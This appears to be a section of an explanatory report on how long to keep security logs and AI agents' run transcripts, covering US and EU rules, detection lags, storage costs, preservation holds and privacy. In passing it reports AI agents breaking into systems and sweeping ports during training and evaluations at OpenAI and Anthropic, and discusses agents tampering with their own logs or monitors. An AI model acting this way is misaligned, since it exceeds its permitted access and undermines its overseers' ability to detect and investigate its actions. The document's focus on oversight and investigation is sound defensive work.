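The US government has shortened the period for which its agencies must keep security logs. A 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, required 30 months, with 12 in active storage and 18 in cheaper cold storage, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* (2026). The White House budget office cancelled that memorandum on May 22, 2026. Its replacement, Vought (2026), *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. "Searchable" means analysts can use the logs immediately, while "retrievable" allows for steps such as copying them back from an archive. National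 security systems are exempt.

Vought argues that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies. There is evidence for this in Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), which reports that, according to the government's auditors, 20 of 23 agencies missed the old memorandum's August 2023 deadline. An agency that keeps a year of usable logs is better off than one that is required to keep 30 months but doesn't. However, a year of logs would not have been enough to trace a theft like that of the Microsoft key, if that key was stolen in 2021.

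The new periods are not yet fully in place. CISA published its detailed guidance on August 20, which set the deadlines for agencies running. They had 90 days to submit a plan and have until mid-December to reach the first required performance level. Barmettler (2026) notes in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that the level agencies must reach within 320 days requires only three months of searchable logs, but the memorandum separately requires six. An agency could therefore reach that level and still violate the memorandum.

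The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, to record events automatically. The companies that provide or use these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, require something different. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for others. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

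Even when the duties begin, they will not cover most of the agents in the incidents of 2026, because an agent that writes code or takes a hacking test inside an AI company usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act. A company could bring such an agent into scope by putting it to a high-risk use. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that a company that does this with someone else's AI system takes on the duties of a provider.

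California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers who redact the safety documents it makes them publish to keep the unredacted versions for five years. That period is longer, but the documents describe how a company manages risk, so an investigator could not use them to learn what a particular agent did.

### How the periods compare with detection lags

Some intrusions last far longer than Mandiant's overall median of 14 days. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who get IT jobs under false identities. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a tool they install on network equipment that security software rarely covers, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

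A company that keeps logs for R days and discovers an intrusion L days after it began has lost the first L − R days of the record. The table rounds the longest lag to 400 days.

| Retention period | Lost after 14 days | Lost after 122 days | Lost after 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Nothing | First 92 days | First 370 days |
| 90 days, a common standard | Nothing | First 32 days | First 310 days |
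| 180 days, Microsoft's default for standard customers | Nothing | Nothing | First 220 days |
| 1 year, the US federal minimum | Nothing | Nothing | First 35 days |
| 2 years, Microsoft's goal for its own logs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The first days of an intrusion matter most for backward tracing because they show how the intruder got in. A company that kept logs for only 90 days and discovered a typical espionage case would have records of about three-quarters of the intrusion, but probably not of how it began. Mandiant therefore recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and copying network equipment logs to central storage.

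A company should keep logs for longer than the median, because half of all intrusions last longer than that. The published lags may also be too short, because an investigator whose logs go back 90 days can't confirm that an intruder arrived 150 days ago, and may record the earliest surviving trace as the start. This may have happened with Storm-0558. The median has fallen from 146 days in 2015, but SecurityWeek reports that intrusions lasting between one and six months have become more common.

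Agents' actions have gone unnoticed for similar periods. In August 2026 Anthropic found a break-in that dated from January, which a company keeping logs for only six months would probably have missed. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping the logs of agents that can reach sensitive systems or the internet, and two years is safer. Whether the second year is worthwhile depends on how much it costs and whose information the logs contain.

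### What to keep from an agent's run

CISA's guidance now covers AI systems. According to Barmettler, CISA tells agencies to log prompts, model outputs, the agent's decisions and actions, and the model's lineage (where the model came from and how it has changed). These logs are a good start, but an in-depth investigation of an agent requires more.

| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
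|---|---|
| Complete inputs and outputs of every model call and tool call | Establish what the agent had read when it acted |
| A synchronised time for every action | Put events on different machines in order and rule out causes that came too late |
| The exact model version and its settings | Rerun the incident with one thing changed |
| The identity and permissions behind each action, and who started the agent | Tell agents apart and judge whether an action was allowed |
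| Network and system logs that the agent can't write to | Check the transcript and find runs that have no transcript |
| Changes to logging and monitoring | Tell a quiet period from one when the monitor was off |

Tool outputs are easy to overlook because they can be long and the agent didn't write them, but they often contain whatever led the agent to act.

Investigators need to know when each action took place, but timestamps are easy to overlook. Most of the agents' actions in the Hugging Face case had no recorded times, so METR had to estimate them. Vought requires agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable source, which costs little and can't be done retroactively.

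Identifying which agent acted is harder, because agents start other agents and often share logins. If 50 agents share one login, the server's log shows only that one of them deleted a file. The victims of Storm-0558 had a similar problem because the logs Microsoft gave them did not link tokens that came from the same sign-in. The Board recommended that providers link all such tokens and include those links in customers' logs. A company could do the same for agents by giving each one its own identity and recording which agent or employee started it.

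To rerun an incident, the company needs a working copy of the model as well as its name. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, which is small compared with the transcripts. A company that rents a model from a provider can't keep a copy itself, so it should find out how long the provider will keep the old version available.

The agent must not be able to alter these records. The highest level in Vought's scheme requires encryption, regular reviews of who has access, and two separate approvals before anyone retires old logs. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that an attacker who takes over the logging system can prevent detection or corrupt evidence. An agent that maintains a company's servers should not have permission to maintain the server that holds its own logs.

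AI-written summaries can't replace the original records. CISA treats the summaries as derived data and wants agencies to keep each one linked to the record it came from. METR's AI analysts misread some transcripts, and the investigators could catch those errors only because they still had the transcripts.

### The cost of storing and of rereading

Suppose a company produces a million transcripts a day, averaging 2 MB each. That comes to 2 TB a day, or 730 TB a year. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping a full year of transcripts costs about $14,600 a month, or $175,000 a year.

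Having a model read them costs far more. At about four characters per token, a 2 MB transcript contains about 500,000 tokens. If the model costs $1 per million tokens, reading one transcript costs 50 cents, and reading all of the year's transcripts costs about $182 million.

| What the company does with a year of transcripts | Cost |
|---|---|
| Stores them for a year | $175,000 |
| Searches for key phrases, then has a model read the 2% that match | $3.65 million, plus the search |
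| Has a model read all of them once | $182 million |

These prices are assumptions, but even if the model cost a tenth as much to use, reading everything once would cost about 100 times as much as storing it for a year. A company therefore shouldn't limit its logs to what it can afford to read, because it can store everything at modest cost and pay for a careful reading only when it knows what to look for.

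Compression and cheaper storage reduce the cost further. The federal rule would allow the company to keep the latest six months of transcripts in storage at $20 per terabyte per month and the older six months in an archive at $2, which would lower the yearly cost to about $96,000. Searching the archive takes longer, but this matters little for events that are at least six months old.

Storage becomes expensive if the company saves the input to every model call separately, because each input repeats most of the run so far. Suppose a run makes 300 calls and its transcript grows steadily to 2 MB. The average input is then about 1 MB, so the saved inputs take up 300 MB, or 150 times the size of the transcript. At a million runs a day, that is about 110,000 TB a year, which costs about $26 million to store.

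The company can avoid this by saving each piece of text once and recording which pieces went into each call. An investigator can then rebuild exactly what the model received at any step. The list of pieces takes up little space.

CISA also warns against using an analysis platform as the only store of logs. These platforms become expensive as log volume grows, and they often reshape data as it arrives. If the platform drops an unrecognised field and no other copy exists, nobody can recover that data.

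### Freezing deletion after a trigger

A retention period long enough to cover the detection lag can still be too short for the investigation. Suppose a company keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intrusion 80 days after it began. The company still has the whole record, but the oldest logs will start to disappear ten days later. If the investigation ends 120 days after the intrusion began, the logs from the first 30 days of the intrusion will be gone.

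A preservation hold prevents this by suspending deletion for a set of records. It should begin automatically when a serious trigger fires, before anyone has decided whether the event was harmless. If a hold began only after a reviewer confirmed a problem, a reviewer who was convinced by a false explanation would end the inquiry and let the evidence expire.

Holds can begin with much less suspicion than shutdowns, because they don't interrupt anyone's work. At the prices above, keeping one more day's worth of the company's transcripts for a year costs $480. After the port sweep of June 27, OpenAI's staff could have preserved the evaluation's records while letting the evaluation run, and anyone who later questioned that decision would have had the evidence.

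The hold should cover more than the run that triggered the alert. At the start, an investigator doesn't know which other runs used the same login or read the same messages, so a sensible first hold includes every record still on file from the affected systems. Investigators can release records as they rule them out. Each hold also needs a review date, or a company with frequent alerts would end up keeping everything indefinitely.

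A company can't extend another company's retention period. If an agent has used an outside service, the investigator should ask that service on the first day of the investigation to preserve its logs. Vought requires agencies to give logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a suspected breach, but this won't help if the logs expired before the request arrived.

### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

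Privacy is a strong reason to delete transcripts, unlike cost. A transcript can contain anything the agent read, including medical records, private emails and working passwords. A thief can steal far more from a company that keeps two years of transcripts than from one that keeps a month's, and employees with access can misuse them too. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and the possibility of a future investigation is a weak reason for keeping everyone's data for years. Vought also requires CISA's guidance to ensure that agencies' logs don't capture or expose data unlawfully.

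Some AI providers offer zero-retention contracts, under which they do not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after answering. A hospital or law firm may be unable to use the service without one. The provider then can't search those runs for kinds of misbehaviour discovered later.

Privacy protections also slowed the response to Storm-0558. Microsoft knew which people the group had targeted, but legal restrictions initially kept it from telling government agencies which of their employees' personal accounts were affected. Microsoft suggested that the government obtain a warrant. The FBI received a list of affected accounts on July 10, 24 days after the State Department contacted Microsoft. The delay made it harder for the agencies to help their employees. The restrictions exist for good reason, since few people would want their email provider to be free to tell their employer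 about their private accounts.

The conflict is mildest for agents that a company runs for itself. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during training and evaluations, which normally involve no customers, so a zero-retention contract would seldom be a reason to delete the transcripts. The transcripts still need protection, because an agent that breaks into a system may copy strangers' data into them. But a company could restrict access to them and keep them for two years without breaking a promise to any customer.

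For customers' runs, there are several options between keeping everything and keeping nothing.

| What the company keeps | What an investigator can still do | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text for 90 days, then only tool calls and network records for two years | Trace an old action to a run | The reasoning and most of what the agent had read |
| Text with consistent codes in place of names and other personal details | Follow one person or account through a run without knowing who it is | Details that the filter removed by mistake |
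| A random 1% of runs in full for two years | Estimate how common a newly discovered behaviour was | 99% of incidents confined to one run |
| Only the runs that a monitor flagged | Reinvestigate those runs | Everything the monitor didn't recognise |
| Encrypted transcripts that only the customer can unlock | Investigate with the customer's consent | Runs that the customer won't unlock |

Keeping only flagged runs is the worst option for a look-back sweep, though it is the most tempting because it deletes nearly all the harmless data. Anthropic could not have searched 481 million transcripts if it had kept only those a monitor had flagged. Also keeping a small random sample makes up for some of this loss. In the example above, 1% of a year's transcripts would take up 7.3 TB and cost under $2,000 a year to store.

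Consistent codes preserve more of the evidence. If the software replaces an email address with the same code wherever it appears, an investigator can still see that the agent read the address on a web page and later sent a file to it. An ordinary hash is a poor code because anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the company stores the key separately.

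If a customer insists on zero retention, the contract should specify who keeps the evidence. In 2023 neither Microsoft nor the Commerce Department had the older mail-access log, because Commerce had not bought it and Microsoft had not collected it. The provider could require the customer to keep a record of the agent's tool calls and network connections for a year, and to preserve it unchanged if either party reports an incident.
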